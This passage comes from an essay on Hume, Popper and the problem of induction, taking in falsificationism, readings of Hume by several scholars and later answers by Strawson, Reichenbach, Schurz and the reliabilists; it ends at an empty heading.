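Frederick accepts the consequence for the tenth-storey window. He remarks that somebody who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies has many ways to try other than jumping. That is true, but it doesn't give her a reason not to jump. On his view, if she steps out because she hopes the law is false, she makes no mistake in reasoning. Most people will take this as a sign that something has gone wrong, but Frederick's position has the merit of being what remains of Popper's philosophy without any trace of induction.

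Elie Zahar, a philosopher in Popper's tradition, took the opposite course. In a passage Frederick quotes, Zahar says that theoretical science can do without judgements about how laws will perform in future, but that technology can't avoid the notion of reliability. Frederick replies that we may want reliable theories, but would be deluding ourselves to think we had them.

### What scientists tell governments

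The same difficulty affects advice that guides large government spending. Norton's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2021 report on the physical science runs to nearly 2,400 pages and draws on more than 14,000 publications. The word "Popper" appears in it once, in a list of values that scientists may use to judge theories.

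The panel states its confidence in its findings, from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how far experts agree. Where it can, it also states a likelihood, using words with fixed meanings. "Virtually certain" means a probability of 99 to 100 per cent, "very likely" 90 to 100, "likely" 66 to 100, and "very unlikely" 0 to 10. The panel called it extremely likely that human influence is the main driver of the warming of the upper ocean since the 1970s. It makes predictions in the same terms. It judged that the average global temperature in the last two decades of this century will very likely be 3.3 to 5.7 degrees above its late nineteenth-century level if emissions are very high, and 1.0 to 1.8 degrees above that level if they are very low.

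Norton thinks the panel could hardly persuade governments to act if all it could say for its theories was that nobody had refuted them yet. A falsificationist might reply that whether an argument persuades governments doesn't show whether it is rational. They can also defend climate policy on the grounds that the theories that imply further warming have survived many attempts to refute them, and a plan that assumes no warming conflicts with those theories. Anyone who defends that plan should have to produce a rival theory and expose it to tests.

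He can also check the panel's grades. If it had called a hundred independent outcomes very likely, and each really had a probability of at least 90 per cent, the chance of only sixty or fewer happening would be less than one in a billion. Popper's methodological rule allows scientists to treat a result this improbable as a refutation. But if ninety-five had happened, he couldn't count this as a reason to trust the panel's next grade.

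Falsificationists can also accept theories about how likely events are. For example, a town may be able to build a sea wall for £10 million that would prevent £100 million of losses in a flood. If money is all that matters, the wall is worth building when the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent. If a theory of tides and storms implies that the chance is 20 per cent, the council can deduce from it that they should build the wall.

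If a second unrefuted theory implies a chance of 5 per cent, the council needs to know how much weight to give each theory. With equal weights, the chance of a flood is 12.5 per cent and they should build. If the second theory gets three times the weight of the first, the chance is 8.75 per cent and they shouldn't. The panel's scales are partly meant to answer such questions, since they grade how strongly the evidence supports a finding. Popper can tell the council to test both theories further, which is good advice if they have time before a flood, but he can't tell them how to weight the theories until a test refutes one.

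## Did Hume think it unreasonable to trust induction?

Popper put up with difficulties like the council's partly because he thought the alternative was to give up on reason. On his reading, Hume showed that no argument supports induction, saw that people can't live without it, and concluded that human knowledge rests on an irrational habit. Popper admired Hume's rationality, but thought that these results had turned him into "a believer in an irrationalist epistemology". If Hume did reach that conclusion, anyone who values reason has a strong motive to look for an alternative. Some pages of the *Treatise* fit Popper's reading quite well, but the irrationalist view is hard to find in the *Enquiry*.

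### Russell and Stove

Bertrand Russell read Hume similarly. In his *History of Western Philosophy* (1945) he wrote that Hume's philosophy represents "the bankruptcy of eighteenth-century reasonableness", and he thought Hume's scepticism in a sense insincere, since Hume couldn't keep it up in practice. Popper recalls in *Realism and the Aim of Science* that soon after he first came to London, in the autumn of 1935, he heard Russell speak on the limits of empiricism. Russell believed that empirical knowledge comes from induction, and Hume's criticism had deeply impressed him, so he suggested that we have to assume a principle of induction that we can't support by induction.

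The Australian philosopher David Stove thought that Hume's sceptical conclusion depends on an unstated assumption. Everybody agrees that the inference from past loaves to the next is deductively invalid. But to conclude that past loaves give us no reason to expect nourishment from the next, Stove argued, Hume also needs the premise that an argument gives a reason for its conclusion only if it is deductively valid. Stove called this premise deductivism, thought it false, and accused Popper of accepting it. Without it, Hume has shown only that experience can't make us certain about the next loaf.

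The text counts against Stove. If Hume had recognised only deductive reasons, he could have stopped after showing that nobody can demonstrate the uniformity principle. Instead he asks whether a probable argument could support it, and he rejects such arguments because they are circular, not because they fall short of proof. In the *Treatise* he calls knowledge and probability two "degrees of evidence" and asks whether either supports the principle. In *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction*, Qu regards Millican's and Don Garrett's criticisms of the deductivist reading as decisive.

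Stove found deductivism in Hume's claim that every probable argument presupposes the uniformity principle. He took "presupposes" to mean that the argument is invalid without the principle and valid with it. But the claim is better understood to mean that, without the principle, the fact that past loaves nourished us doesn't make it even slightly more likely that the next one will, as in the case of the eater who treats loaves as independent. Hume can say this without assuming that only deduction gives reasons.

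Stove's charge fits Popper better than it fits Hume, because Popper holds that science uses only deductive reasoning and that observed instances have no bearing on unobserved ones.

### Just inferences and madmen

Hume says in the *Treatise*, in the same paragraph as his charge that induction is circular, that cause and effect is the only relation "on which we can found a just inference from one object to another". It would be strange to call an inference just while proving it unreasonable. In the *Enquiry* he says that since fire produces both heat and light, we may justly infer the one from the other. He also says that only a fool or madman would dispute the authority of experience, the "great guide of human life", and that he wants to examine the principle that gives it "this mighty authority". He takes it for granted that experience has authority and asks where that authority comes from.

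A defender of Popper can explain these remarks away, though not all of them easily. When Hume says that we may justly infer the next loaf's effect from past loaves, his preface, "I shall allow, if you please", sounds like a concession for the sake of argument. "Just" might mean only that an inference follows the usual rules, as a chess player can call a move legal without thinking the rules have any deeper basis. We may call a man mad for lacking a normal instinct rather than for overlooking an argument.

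Other passages are more sceptical. Hume concludes his argument in the *Treatise* by saying that reason can't satisfy us "why we shou'd extend that experience" beyond the cases we have observed. The word "should" suggests that he is asking about more than what causes our beliefs. Millican (2012), in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, points to a blunter sentence later in the same book, where Hume says that even after we have often observed two things together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about things we haven't experienced. He may mean only that we have no argument for such inferences, but it's understandable if Popper and Russell took the sentence at face value.

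### The leaky ship

The best evidence for Popper's reading is *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of the *Treatise*'s first book. Hume compares himself there to a sailor who has struck many shoals, narrowly escaped shipwreck, and now proposes to sail round the world in the same leaky vessel. He says that even after his most careful reasoning, he can give no reason to accept the conclusion and feels only a strong inclination to see things that way.

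He then faces a dilemma. If he believes whatever his imagination suggests, he will fall into absurdities. If he trusts only the understanding, by which he means the more general and settled habits of the imagination, then the understanding will destroy itself and leave "not the lowest degree of evidence" for any proposition. In practice, a trivial feature of the mind saves us, which is that we find it hard to follow long and abstract arguments. He can't turn this into a rule against abstract argument, because that would abolish science, and because he has just used an abstract argument to reach the rule. So he finds he can choose only "betwixt a false reason and none at all". Soon he is ready to regard no opinion as more probable than any other.

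Here Hume does accept inductive scepticism, at least for a moment, but he reaches it through his scepticism about reason, not his argument about induction. When he says that the understanding destroys itself, he refers the reader to an earlier section where he argues, much as one of Popper's defenders did on LessWrong, that doubts about our own judgement, and then doubts about those doubts, reduce any probability to nothing. Hume's version is no better, since someone who doubts her estimate may have set it too low as easily as too high.

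So the crisis is worst where it depends on Hume's weakest reasoning. Someone could accept everything he says about bread, reject the regress of doubts, and never feel that all opinions are equally probable.

Reason doesn't cure Hume of his sceptical doubts. He dines, plays backgammon, and talks with his friends, and after three or four hours his speculations seem "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous". This fits Popper's reading, since Hume returns to his beliefs because he can't help it. Hume even says that everyone who reasons or believes anything is certainly a fool. But he attributes these sentiments to "spleen and indolence", and then offers a rule. Reason "ought to be assented to" when it is lively and mixes with some propensity. Otherwise it has no title to influence us.

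Garrett calls this the Title Principle and takes it to be Hume's standard for deciding which reasoning to accept. It would let us expect bread to nourish us, which everyone is strongly inclined to do, and ignore a long series of doubts about doubts, which hardly anyone is inclined to follow. Popper could rightly object that liveliness isn't a sign of truth. Still, the rule concerns what we ought to believe, so someone who thought all beliefs equally irrational would have no use for it.

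### What moves the mind?

Garrett and David Owen think Popper's reading goes wrong earlier, because Hume's argument was never about whether induction is reasonable. Their best evidence is that Hume asks in the *Treatise* "whether we are determin'd by reason to make the transition" or by an association of ideas, and answers that association moves us. On the face of it, this is a claim about psychology. Garrett states the conclusion as "reasoning cannot cause the crossing of an inductive gap". The woman who refuses a second berry may reason about it, but she didn't get the assumption that like causes have like effects from reasoning.

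Owen adds that the causal reading explains why Hume offers custom as his solution. If Hume had asked what justifies our inferences, a theory of habit would not have answered the question. Garrett thinks the argument has enormous consequences for what we ought to believe, but that Hume wisely puts off assessing them until the end of each book.

The causal reading works less well for the *Enquiry*, where Hume asks for the "foundation" of our conclusions from experience. Cottrell (2024), in *Natural Teleology in Hume's "Sceptical Solution"*, and Qu both compare this use of the word with another passage. There Hume says that someone asked why he believes in some absent fact must give another fact as his reason, and must finally arrive at something he perceives or remembers. Otherwise his belief is "entirely without foundation". If "foundation" meant "cause", Hume would be saying that such a belief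 has no cause, and he thought everything has one. The belief would lack warrant, but Cottrell suggests that wishful thinking or indoctrination might cause it.

That argument seems sound, so in the *Enquiry* Hume is asking, at least in part, what entitles us to our expectations. Garrett and Owen's reading remains plausible for the *Treatise*.

Louis Loeb connects the causal question more closely to the question of justification. He argues that, for Hume, a person's belief can't be justified by reasoning that the person could have gone through but didn't. If someone expects bread to nourish him only out of habit, a philosopher's argument for the same conclusion doesn't justify his expectation. If Hume held this view, then by showing that reasoning doesn't produce our expectations, he also showed that it doesn't justify them, though something else might.

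### Do we need a foundation?

Tom Beauchamp and Alexander Rosenberg, in *Hume and the Problem of Causation* (1981), think Hume was attacking only the rationalist view that reason alone can discover what must follow from what, and had no complaint against induction. The first half of the *Enquiry*'s argument, that nobody can discover causes without experience, supports this reading. Hume also drew up rules for judging causes and effects, which would be odd if he thought every such judgement equally bad.

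But by the second half of the argument, Hume has granted us all the experience we could want. He asks what supports the conclusions we draw from it, and he rejects the answer that induction has always worked. Most empiricists would give that answer, and a rationalist has no special reason to, so Hume's target must be wider than Beauchamp and Rosenberg allow.

Millican also blames a rationalist assumption, but without weakening Hume's argument. He starts from Hume's question in the last section of the *Enquiry*, "What is meant by a sceptic?" A person can doubt that induction has a rational basis without criticising anyone for using it. In Millican's view, Hume's negative argument shows that induction has no independent rational warrant, and his praise of experience shows that he thinks we should use it anyway. These conflict only if we should never trust a method without such a warrant. Millican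 thinks Hume regarded that requirement as a prejudice shared by René Descartes and the extreme sceptics.

Millican's evidence is what Hume says about Descartes, who recommended doubting all our faculties until we had proved them truthful from some principle that couldn't be false. Hume replies that there is no such principle, and that even if there were, we couldn't take a step beyond it without using the faculties we were supposed to be doubting. Millican concludes that Hume would have us trust our faculties to begin with, and withdraw that trust only if we find that they mislead us. The sceptic would then have to show that induction misleads us, and proving that it has no foundation would not be enough.

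The sceptic's argument still has force. Hume says that the sceptic "justly" points out that custom, like other instincts, may deceive us. He also calls it the "whimsical condition of mankind" that we must act and reason and believe without being able to satisfy ourselves about the foundations of doing so. He seems to feel this as a loss. Falkenstein similarly thinks Hume declares our natural beliefs "ultimately unjustifiable" and still builds a logic of probable reasoning on them. He counts this among Hume's great achievements.

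Millican's reading explains more of the text than Popper's because it accounts for both Hume's sceptical argument and his praise of experience. Popper was right that Hume found no argument for induction, but wrong to suppose that Hume must therefore have thought it unreasonable to rely on induction.

### Can custom justify a belief?

Qu thinks Hume went further and found a justification in custom itself. Hume writes in the *Enquiry* that if argument doesn't lead the mind from past to future, some principle of "equal weight and authority" must do so. The phrase could mean that custom has as much influence as argument, or that it has as much right to our trust. Qu finds three other places where Hume uses these words together. In two of them, Hume seems to mean the weight something deserves, as when he says that we must give each possible outcome weight in proportion to how often it has occurred.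 In the third, which is only about influence, he says that popular fame can please even a man who despises the common people, because there are so many of them. Qu admits that the comparison is inconclusive.

The context provides a stronger argument. Hume is reassuring readers who fear that his philosophy will undermine the reasonings of common life. Qu asks why anybody would fear this if Hume had only discovered something about the causes of belief. People would worry only if they thought that a belief without reason behind it was unjustified, and Hume answers the worry by pointing to custom. But he ends the sentence by saying that custom "will preserve its influence as long as human nature remains the same", which may mean only that we will go on believing. Qu grants that this clause suits the causal reading, but takes it as an addition to a claim about justification.

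Qu calls the justification that custom provides "consequent". On this view, we give our faculties provisional authority, use them to examine custom, and find that they approve of it. On Cottrell's reading, custom has the natural function of giving us true beliefs about the affairs of common life, and an inference is just when custom is performing that function well. This would allow us to infer that the next loaf will nourish us, but not what caused the universe. His reading also gives the word "just" a definite meaning, which the chess comparison doesn't.

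In *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise* (2002), Loeb offered a different standard, arguing that Hume counts a belief as justified if it comes from a mechanism that tends to produce stable beliefs. Custom does well by this standard, since long and uniform experience produces settled expectations. The standard also helps to explain why the crisis in the *Treatise* is so alarming. Hume complains there that his opinions "loosen and fall of themselves", and afterwards hopes that philosophers will arrive at steady principles. But his ordinary beliefs collapsed when he thought hard about them and recovered when he stopped. If stability justifies them, they seem to be justified only for people who don't reflect too much.

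On Nathan Sasser's purely practical reading, Hume never answers the sceptic about evidence, and answers only the question of what to do. The end of the *Treatise*'s first book gives this reading good support. There Hume asks what obligation he is under to waste his time on painful reasoning, and what use it could be to mankind or to himself. He returns to philosophy because he is curious and ambitious, and would otherwise be "a loser in point of pleasure". He prefers philosophy to superstition because we ought to choose the guide that is "safest and most agreeable", and "generally speaking, the errors in religion are dangerous; those in philosophy only ridiculous."

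None of this is evidence that philosophy's conclusions are true, so if Sasser is right, Popper was nearly right about the *Treatise*. But a practical reading has trouble with the phrase "just inference", since being safe or pleasant doesn't make an inference just. The *Enquiry* also has less need of a cure, because it has no crisis like the one in the *Treatise*.

So Hume seems to have thought it reasonable to trust induction, in some sense of "reasonable" that doesn't require an argument for induction. His readers still disagree about what that sense is. Popper used the word in his own sense.

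### Belief philosophers

In his 1967 lecture *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper called Descartes, Locke, Berkeley, Hume, Kant and Russell "belief philosophers" because they were interested in our subjective beliefs and their origins. He thought philosophers should instead ask how to find better and bolder theories, and that "critical preference counts, but not belief".

Popper distinguishes knowledge as a state of somebody's mind from knowledge in an objective sense, which consists of theories, problems and arguments. If a computer printed books of logarithms that nobody ever opened, he says, they would still contain knowledge. He also imagines two disasters in which people lose all their machines and all memory of how to make and use them. If the libraries survive and people can still learn from books, he thinks civilisation could recover after much suffering. If the libraries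 burn too, he thinks it wouldn't return for many millennia. He concludes that traditional epistemology, Hume's included, is "irrelevant, in a pretty strict sense of the word" to scientific knowledge.

Nobody believes a logarithm that nobody has read, so Hume has no belief to explain there. But someone who expects a loaf to nourish him does have a belief, and Hume wants to know how he got it and what justification he has for it. The philosopher Parusnikova says that Hume and Popper belonged to different eras and "dealt with very different problems". In Hume's time, philosophy had begun to centre on the individual and his ability to know things, and Hume took from the ancient sceptics a calm acceptance that reason is weak.

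| | Hume | Popper |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person's belief that the next loaf will nourish him | The theory that all such bread nourishes, whether or not anyone believes it |
| Question | What leads him to the belief, and with what authority? | Has the theory survived criticism better than its rivals? |
| Answer | Custom leads him to it, and no argument does | Severe tests may refute some of the rivals |
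| Meaning of "rational" | Strictly, resting on argument; more loosely, the product of a just inference | Open to criticism, and given up if it fails |

The last row is awkward for Popper's charge of irrationalism. Our expectations about bread are irrational if "irrational" means only unsupported by argument. But then so is acting on even the best tested theory, since Popper himself says we have no good reason to expect it to succeed. If "rational" means open to criticism, a follower of Hume can be as rational as anyone. Hume makes two remarks that Popper could have written. He closes the first book of the *Treatise* hoping for a set of opinions that, even if not true, "might stand the test of the most critical examination", and he adds that a true sceptic will be diffident about his doubts as well as his convictions.

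Hume and Popper still disagree, because Hume thinks the bread that nourished us in the past gives us some authority for expecting the next loaf to do the same, and Popper thinks it gives us none. This is a dispute about evidence, and we can't settle it by saying that Hume was interested in beliefs and Popper in theories.

Popper can't keep belief out altogether either. He says that scientists needn't believe their theories, but that they choose what to work on by guessing which research will be fruitful. He allows us to call such a guess a subjective belief, since it is the basis of an action. Likewise, a library can hold both the steady law and the midnight law, but the woman on the tenth floor has to expect one or the other before she leaves her room.

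## What is the Humean case for preferring induction?

The woman on the tenth floor has to expect something, and Hume would tell her to expect what has always happened to falling bodies. His reasons are scattered through the *Treatise* and the *Enquiry*, and they count against different alternatives to induction: believing nothing about the unobserved, expecting the reverse of what has happened so far, trusting oracles and omens, or relying on an untested theory. Hume doesn't claim that any of these reasons proves the future will resemble the past.

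### Nobody can stop

Hume's simplest reason for preferring induction is that we can't help using it. In the *Treatise* (Hume Texts Online), he imagines being asked whether he sincerely thinks that everything is uncertain. He answers that nobody has ever sincerely and constantly held that view, because nature "has determin'd us to judge as well as to breathe and feel". He concludes that anyone who argues against a total sceptic has "disputed without an antagonist".

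This counts against suspending belief, since there is little point in recommending what nobody can do. It doesn't count against people who form their expectations in some unusual way, because they are judging too. It also covers less than Hume suggests. A doctor can't help expecting a flame to burn her, but she can easily suspend judgement about a new drug until she has seen more patients. Popper was mainly interested in scientific theories, and people usually have some choice about whether to believe those.

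A mistake may also be unavoidable, as in Hume's own example of a man hung from a high tower in an iron cage. The man knows from experience that the iron will hold, yet he can't stop trembling with fear when he looks down. Custom produces his fear as well as his confidence, because he has so often found that heights and falls go together. Hume thinks the confidence is right and the fear is wrong, so he can't consistently hold that an expectation is right just because we can't avoid it.

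### What custom does for us

Hume also argues that people couldn't survive without custom. If past experience didn't lead us to expect anything, we would know nothing beyond what we sense or remember, and we couldn't work out how to achieve any goal. He says custom produces "a kind of pre-established harmony" between the course of nature and our thoughts.

Hume thinks it fortunate that something as important as induction doesn't depend on reasoning, which is slow, absent in early infancy, and liable to error throughout life. Just as we can move our limbs without knowing anything about muscles and nerves, he says, an instinct makes our thoughts follow the course of events, though we know nothing of the forces behind them.

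We have good reason not to expect the reverse of what has happened. A child who has burned her hand and expects the next flame to be pleasant will soon burn it again. Quine remarked in *Natural Kinds* that creatures who are habitually wrong in their inductions have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die" before they reproduce. Natural selection can thus explain why our expectations tend to match the course of nature, a harmony that Hume left for people who enjoy finding purposes in nature to admire. Expecting the reverse is also hard. If flames have always been hot, the next might be lukewarm or freezing, and a child following the rule "expect something different" can't work out which to prepare for.

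But our only evidence that custom is useful is its past success. Natural selection fitted our habits to the conditions in which our ancestors lived, so their past success won't reassure someone who doubts that those conditions will last. Hume's argument about circularity applies to his praise of custom, which can only encourage people who already trust experience.

### Correcting one habit by another

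Custom produces prejudices too. Hume's examples are that "an Irishman cannot have wit, and a Frenchman cannot have solidity". People form such rules rashly and keep them even while talking to a witty Irishman. Hume traces these prejudices to the same tendency that produces our good inferences. Habits extend from familiar cases to similar ones, as when a man used to eating pears and peaches makes do with melons when he can't get either.

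Hume thinks that we correct such habits with wider ones. The man in the cage associates heights with falling. But he has also found that things fall only when nothing holds them up, and that unsupported things fall from low places as well, so he can work out that lack of support causes falling and that he is safe. Hume says sceptics will be amused that following general rules is a poor way to reason, yet we can only correct it by following general rules.

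Hume lists eight rules for judging causes and effects in the *Treatise*. A cause must be next to its effect in space and time, must come before it, and must always go with it. The same cause always has the same effect, and the same effect always has the same cause, so one clear experiment can be enough to establish a cause. If different things have the same effect, they must share something that produces it. If similar things have different effects, some difference between them must explain this. If an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause produces part of the effect, though Hume warns against concluding this from a few trials, since warmth becomes more pleasant as it increases but eventually becomes painful. Finally, if something exists for a while without producing the effect, it can't be the whole cause.

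In *Objective Knowledge*, Popper discusses a French village where people died after eating bread that he took to be contaminated with ergot, a fungus that grows on rye. He said that this refuted the law that bread nourishes. By Hume's rule that similar things with different effects must differ in some way, we should look for a difference between this bread and the rest. Once millers know about ergot, they can remove the infected grains. Hume and Popper would agree up to this point. Hume would then let the villagers expect clean bread to nourish them, while Popper would say only that nobody has refuted the revised law that clean bread nourishes.

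Custom also needs correcting when experience is mixed. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume writes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". We reasonably expect better weather in a week of June than in a week of December, but if we are wrong we can't complain, because experience has taught us that the weather varies. He says that a hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other justify only a doubtful expectation, while a hundred against one justify a fairly strong one. On the scale from indifference at 0 to certainty at 1, these come to about 0.33 and 0.98.

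This gives Hume a reason to prefer a well-tested theory to an untested one. He would also want our theories to be modest. A character in the *Enquiry* says that if a ten-ounce weight rises on one side of a scale, we may conclude that the other side holds more than ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it holds more than a hundred. Popper would rather have scientists guess boldly and then test the guess. The two views are compatible if we separate proposing a theory from believing it, as Popper does. A scientist can test the guess of a hundred ounces without believing it more than Hume would allow.

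### A voice in the dark

Hume traced our beliefs about the unobserved to the imagination, so he had to explain why he trusted some products of the imagination and blamed superstitious people for trusting others. His answer in the *Treatise* is that some principles of the imagination are "permanent, irresistable, and universal", such as the one that takes us from causes to effects, while others are changeable and weak. He thought human beings would perish without the first kind but do not need the second. Someone who hears a voice in the dark and concludes that a person is nearby "reasons justly and naturally". Someone tormented by fear of ghosts in the dark also reasons naturally, but only in the sense in which an illness is natural.

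In the *Enquiry*, Hume mentions the prophet Alexander, who set up an oracle in Paphlagonia, now in northern Turkey, and persuaded the emperor Marcus Aurelius to rely on it in a military campaign. According to the Greek satirist Lucian, the oracle promised a victory if the Romans threw two lions into the Danube. They did so and lost about twenty thousand men. Alexander explained that the god had predicted a victory but had not said whose.

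Popper would object to the excuse because it made the prophecy impossible to refute. Hume's objection also applies before the battle. Experience shows that people invent prophecies and enjoy marvels, so a general has good reason to doubt an oracle even if its prediction is precise and not yet refuted. Popper can say that the prediction conflicts with accepted theories of rivers and lions, but not that the poor record of past oracles makes this one less likely to be right.

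Hume's distinction between permanent and changeable principles is less clear than he makes it sound. He admits that the taste for marvels "can never be thoroughly extirpated from human nature", which suggests that it is permanent. He could reply that particular superstitions differ from place to place and contradict each other, as the religions of Rome, Turkey, Siam and China do, whereas people everywhere expect fire to burn. Superstitious people also depend on custom as much as everyone else. Even the general who sent for lions presumably relied on it when he fed his soldiers. This shows that custom is indispensable and superstition isn't, though an indispensable habit could still fail us.

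### A moderate scepticism

In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume's main objection to total scepticism is that no lasting good can come of it. A follower of Copernicus hopes to convince people permanently, and a Stoic hopes to change how they behave. A total sceptic can't expect to do either. If he did convince people, they would stop talking and acting, and would eventually starve. Hume isn't worried about this, because the first trivial event will dispel the sceptic's doubts.

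This doesn't show that the sceptic's argument is mistaken, and Hume says that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to refute. Nor does it count against Popper, who wants people to act on well-tested theories. It also relies on induction, since we predict from past experience that people who stop eating will starve.

Hume recommends a milder scepticism in its place, which he thinks people may reach by taking the sceptic's doubts seriously and then correcting them with common sense. It includes a general modesty. Hume thinks most people see only one side of a question and hate to hesitate, and that they would be less obstinate if they realised how weak human understanding is even at its best. It also limits what we try to find out. Since we can't give a satisfactory reason for believing that a stone will fall, even after a thousand trials, he doubts that we could ever settle how the world began.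 He thinks philosophy should keep to "the reflections of common life, methodized and corrected".

Hume's advice about modesty has held up, but his restriction on inquiry has not. In 1965 the American radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, which other physicists had predicted from the theory that the universe began in a hot, dense state. In Popper's terms, a bold guess had passed a severe test. Cosmologists could still defend their conclusions from experience, as Hume would wish, but he was wrong to decide in advance how much they could learn from it.

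### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known warning against relying on custom. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Suppose he kills it after a hundred breakfasts. On that morning, Laplace's formula gives the chicken a 101/102 chance of being fed again, or about 0.99, which is higher than on any previous morning.

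The story shows that an induction can fail just when the evidence for it is strongest, as Hume knew. He describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard about frost, because nothing in his experience was like it. The prince was wrong, but Hume says he "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony to change his mind.

The death of Russell's chicken doesn't show that it should have used another method. If it had expected nothing, it would not have come for its food, and if it had expected the reverse of what usually happened, it would have run away from the man every morning and starved. A falsificationist chicken would have died too, since the theory that the man brings food had survived a hundred tests. Popper might say that the chicken ought to have looked for a harder test, perhaps by finding out what had happened to older chickens. That is good advice,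 but what happened to them is evidence about its own future only if it can expect the man to treat it as he treated them. Russell drew a similar moral, that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to the chicken.

Hume doesn't say enough about how to refine induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has been under forty on every birthday, which is no reason for her to expect to be under forty on her next. Hume can deal with that case, because her wider experience of seeing other people grow older corrects the narrow pattern. But wider experience can't correct a rule such as the midnight law of gravity, because that rule agrees with everything anybody has seen. Custom determines what we expect, and nobody acquires a habit of expecting things to change at midnight, but this fact about human beings doesn't show that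 the midnight law is false.

### Strawson: what "reasonable" means

Peter Strawson thought that Hume's readers were asking a senseless question when they asked whether induction in general is reasonable. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), he points out that if we ask a man why he believes that all things of one kind have some property, it is a perfectly good answer that he has met a great many of them, in varied conditions, and never an exception. That is what we mean by having good evidence, and being reasonable means fitting our beliefs to the evidence. Strawson compares the question about induction to asking whether the law of the land is legal. We can consult the law to find out whether a particular act is legal, but there is no further law to consult about the law itself.

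Strawson agrees with Hume that induction needs no foundation, and his definition of being reasonable is close to Hume's remark about the wise man. But Hume based his advice on human nature, while Strawson bases his on the meaning of a word, which seems a weaker support. Even if it makes no sense to ask whether a legal system is legal, we can still ask whether it is any good. Laurence BonJour similarly objects that we want to know whether inductive conclusions are likely to be true, and that conforming to our usual standards doesn't guarantee this. Strawson himself allows that whether induction will go on succeeding is a question of fact. Popper could also reply that by "reasonable" he means "open to criticism", and looking up the word wouldn't help the woman in the hotel decide whether to follow him or Strawson.

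### Reichenbach: nothing else would do better

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but still thought we have a reason to use induction. He compared induction to an operation. A doctor may not know whether surgery will save a patient, but if she knows that nothing else could, the patient has a reason to agree to it.

Reichenbach's rule is to assume that the proportion we have observed so far will roughly continue, and to revise that estimate as we observe more. If 90 of the first 100 loaves nourished, we bet that about 90 per cent of later loaves will too. Either the proportion of nourishing loaves settles down in the long run or it doesn't.

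| | The proportion settles down | It never settles down |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the proportion observed so far | Finds it in the end | Fails |
| Use some other method | May or may not find it | Fails |

The argument is valid, and it doesn't assume that nature is uniform. Reichenbach adds that if a soothsayer could foresee events that follow no pattern, we could discover this by induction from the soothsayer's record.

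But "in the end" may be a very long time. A man could expect every loaf to poison him until he has eaten a million, and then go by the proportion he has observed. He too will eventually find the right proportion if there is one, but nobody lives long enough to eat a million loaves. Philosophers who work on formal learning theory, the mathematical study of methods for reaching the truth, have tried to exclude such rules by also requiring speed and few changes of mind. Someone who believes from the start that all loaves nourish will have to change his mind at most once, when a bad loaf turns up. Someone who believes until the millionth loaf that a bad one is coming may have to do so twice. This is a reason to avoid wasted effort, but it doesn't make the next loaf any more likely to nourish.

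The table also leaves out the harm of being wrong. Reichenbach says a man who wants to fish in unknown waters should cast his net, because he will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't. Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, replies that this assumes trying does no harm.

Like several of Hume's arguments, Reichenbach's table gives a practical reason for induction, but that reason depends much less on human nature. It would apply equally to creatures who felt no inclination to expect anything.

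### Schurz: follow the best predictors

The Austrian philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed Reichenbach's answer about the soothsayer in a 2008 paper and a book, *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). He defends a strategy called meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction. The meta-inductivist checks how well each available method has done and averages their predictions, giving more weight to the methods that have outperformed her by a wider margin.

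For example, suppose that three people forecast the chance of rain each day. On a scale from 0 to 1, their scores so far are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and hers is 0.7. She ignores the third, and gives the others weights of 0.2 and 0.1, the amounts by which they have beaten her. If today they say that the chance of rain is 0.9 and 0.6, her forecast is

(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.8.

Schurz proves that in the long run the forecaster's score will be as good as that of the best method available. After *n* forecasts by *m* methods, her score can be at most √(*m*/*n*) behind, which is 0.1 for three methods and 300 forecasts. This holds even if a demon chooses the weather to thwart her. Schurz adds that inductive methods have done best so far, so the forecaster should now rely mainly on them.

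The theorem improves on Reichenbach because it limits how far she can fall behind and applies to soothsayers and scientists alike. It also counts against the eater who expects the reverse, since she would soon ignore him. But it shows only that she will do nearly as well as the best of her advisers, who may all be about to fail. It also covers only a finite number of methods. If she consults the steady law of gravity and the midnight law this evening, their records are equal, so she should expect to hit the street tomorrow at about 12 metres per second, halfway between their predictions. That is fast enough to keep her indoors, but if she also consults a dozen laws much like the midnight law, her forecast falls to about 2 metres per second. She therefore needs a reason to ignore those laws, and most people still rely on Hume's answer, that we are not inclined to believe such ideas.

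### Reliable habits

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a method that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. On that view, past loaves justify the eater's expectation if induction is in fact reliable. The eater who expects the reverse can use his rule's own record to support it, but his beliefs are unjustified because the rule is unreliable.

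James Van Cleve and David Papineau use this idea to defend the argument that induction will work because it has worked. The argument uses induction, but a reliabilist allows this if induction is reliable, even if we don't know beforehand that it is. Papineau concedes that the argument can't persuade a sceptic and says it is "not supposed to do very much". The argument serves as a check, since people who trust induction could have found that it usually failed.

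Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise (1895) suggests that we can't fairly demand more. The tortoise accepts that *p* is true, and that *q* is true if *p* is, but won't conclude that *q* is true. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, that if both of those statements are true then so is *q*. It still won't draw the conclusion, and adding more premises doesn't help. Nobody can justify deduction to someone who refuses to use it, and Popper relies entirely on deduction. He could fairly answer that we can easily imagine an induction leading from true premises to a false conclusion, but can't imagine a valid deduction doing so. The dialogue still shows that everyone has to use some rule before giving an argument for it.

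Reliabilism seems to me the closest of these views to Hume. The harmony he describes between custom and nature is a kind of reliability. He also calls reason "a kind of cause, of which truth is the natural effect", and says we should check it against its past successes and failures. But Hume wanted to know what entitles us to think custom is reliable, and reliabilists say we can be justified without knowing this.

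### Norton: local facts

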